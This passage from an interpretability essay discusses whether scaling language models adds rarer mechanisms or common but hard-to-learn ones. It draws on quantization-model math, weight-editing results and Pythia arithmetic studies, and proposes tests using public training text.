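The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers edited only MLP matrices, and copying an answer from the prompt depends heavily on attention heads, which the edit left intact. The edit could also have damaged recall by removing a shared lookup mechanism instead of the facts themselves. Comparing common facts with rare ones would help to show which was lost, since losing a shared lookup should harm recall of both, while losing narrow storage should harm mainly the rare ones.

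The edit also impaired arithmetic, and the researchers suggest that arithmetic too relies on specialised directions in the weights. Because average curvature also reflects how often a model needs something, this is weaker evidence for narrow rules over a general method than it seems. Sums are uncommon in ordinary text, so even a single method that solved every one of them would matter on only a small fraction of tokens, and the edit might well have deleted parts of it.

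### What a larger model adds

Michaud's 2026 essay gives three possible explanations for why larger models have a lower loss than smaller ones. Larger models might learn mechanisms for increasingly rare cases, they might learn mechanisms that are often useful but hard to learn, or they might do both.

The original quantization model allows for mechanisms that are rarer but not for ones that are larger, because it assumes that every quantum takes up the same number of weights. If sizes differ, a network should favour quanta that are used often relative to their size. A mechanism that helps on one token in 1,000 but needs 100,000 times as many weights as usual would then be learned as late as a mechanism of the usual size that helps on one token in 100 million.

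Loss curves may not distinguish these accounts either. Suppose that a quantum's cost, *d*, is unrelated to its frequency, that extremely high costs are rare enough, and that a network learns every quantum whose frequency divided by cost exceeds a threshold *t*. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Among quanta of cost *d*, the number learned is proportional to (d · t)^(−1/(1+α)).
2. Over all costs, the number of weights needed, *N*, is proportional to t^(−1/(1+α)).
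3. The share of uses that the network still can't handle is proportional to t^(α/(1+α)).
4. Combining the last two steps, that share falls as N^−α.

The original model predicts this exponent when all mechanisms are equally difficult. A larger network could therefore be adding many common but difficult mechanisms while its loss follows the same curve.

If scale adds mainly rarer mechanisms, much of what researchers learn from a small model should still be true of a large one, and each mechanism they have missed should affect few predictions. But there would be too many missing mechanisms to list them all. Michaud and colleagues point out that researchers might forecast a new ability from how often it would help predict the training text.

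If scale adds common but difficult mechanisms, small models are a worse guide to large ones, because researchers could explain most of a small model's behaviour and still know nothing about an operation that a large model uses constantly. However, there might be far fewer such mechanisms to find, and each would explain more. Their frequency in the training text would not be enough to predict when they appear. If scale adds both these and rare mechanisms, researchers would need to search large models for new general mechanisms as well as study small models, and there would still be too many rare mechanisms to list.

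There is some evidence for each account:

| Observation | What it suggests that scale adds |
|---|---|
| Wider networks learned rarer subtasks in the parity experiment | Rarer mechanisms, though the subtasks were all equally difficult |
| The benefit of a long context was similar in models of very different sizes | Not better use of context in general, which even small models acquire |
| Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks than induction heads in models with over a billion weights, but about equally in the smallest model | A general mechanism that is harder to learn |
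| Claude 3.5 Haiku had more features shared between languages than smaller models did | More general mechanisms |
| None of 40 networks learned a 16-bit parity from examples of that task alone | Nothing directly, but it shows that a common task can be too hard to learn |

Fewer studies follow one ability closely as models grow, and the nearest substitute is evidence on how arithmetic develops during training. Nikankin and colleagues found that the narrow rules in the final Pythia-6.9B model accumulated gradually from the earliest checkpoint they examined, at step 23,000 of 143,000. At each checkpoint, rules that survived to the end of training accounted for an average of 79 percent of the rules' total contribution. The model doesn't seem to have relied on a different method before these rules, although it could have done so before step 23,000, when it was still poor at arithmetic. The decline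 in circuit reuse during OLMo's training is also weakly consistent with a growing number of narrow mechanisms.

Models like Pythia, whose training text is public, allow a more direct test. Researchers could collect the tokens that a larger model predicts much better than a smaller one and check how often the knowledge or operation needed for each occurs in that text. If scale adds rare facts, the improved tokens should depend mainly on facts that seldom appear in the text. If it adds difficult general mechanisms, many of the improved tokens should depend on knowledge or operations that are common there, and removing a single part of the larger model should undo the improvement on a wide variety of tokens.
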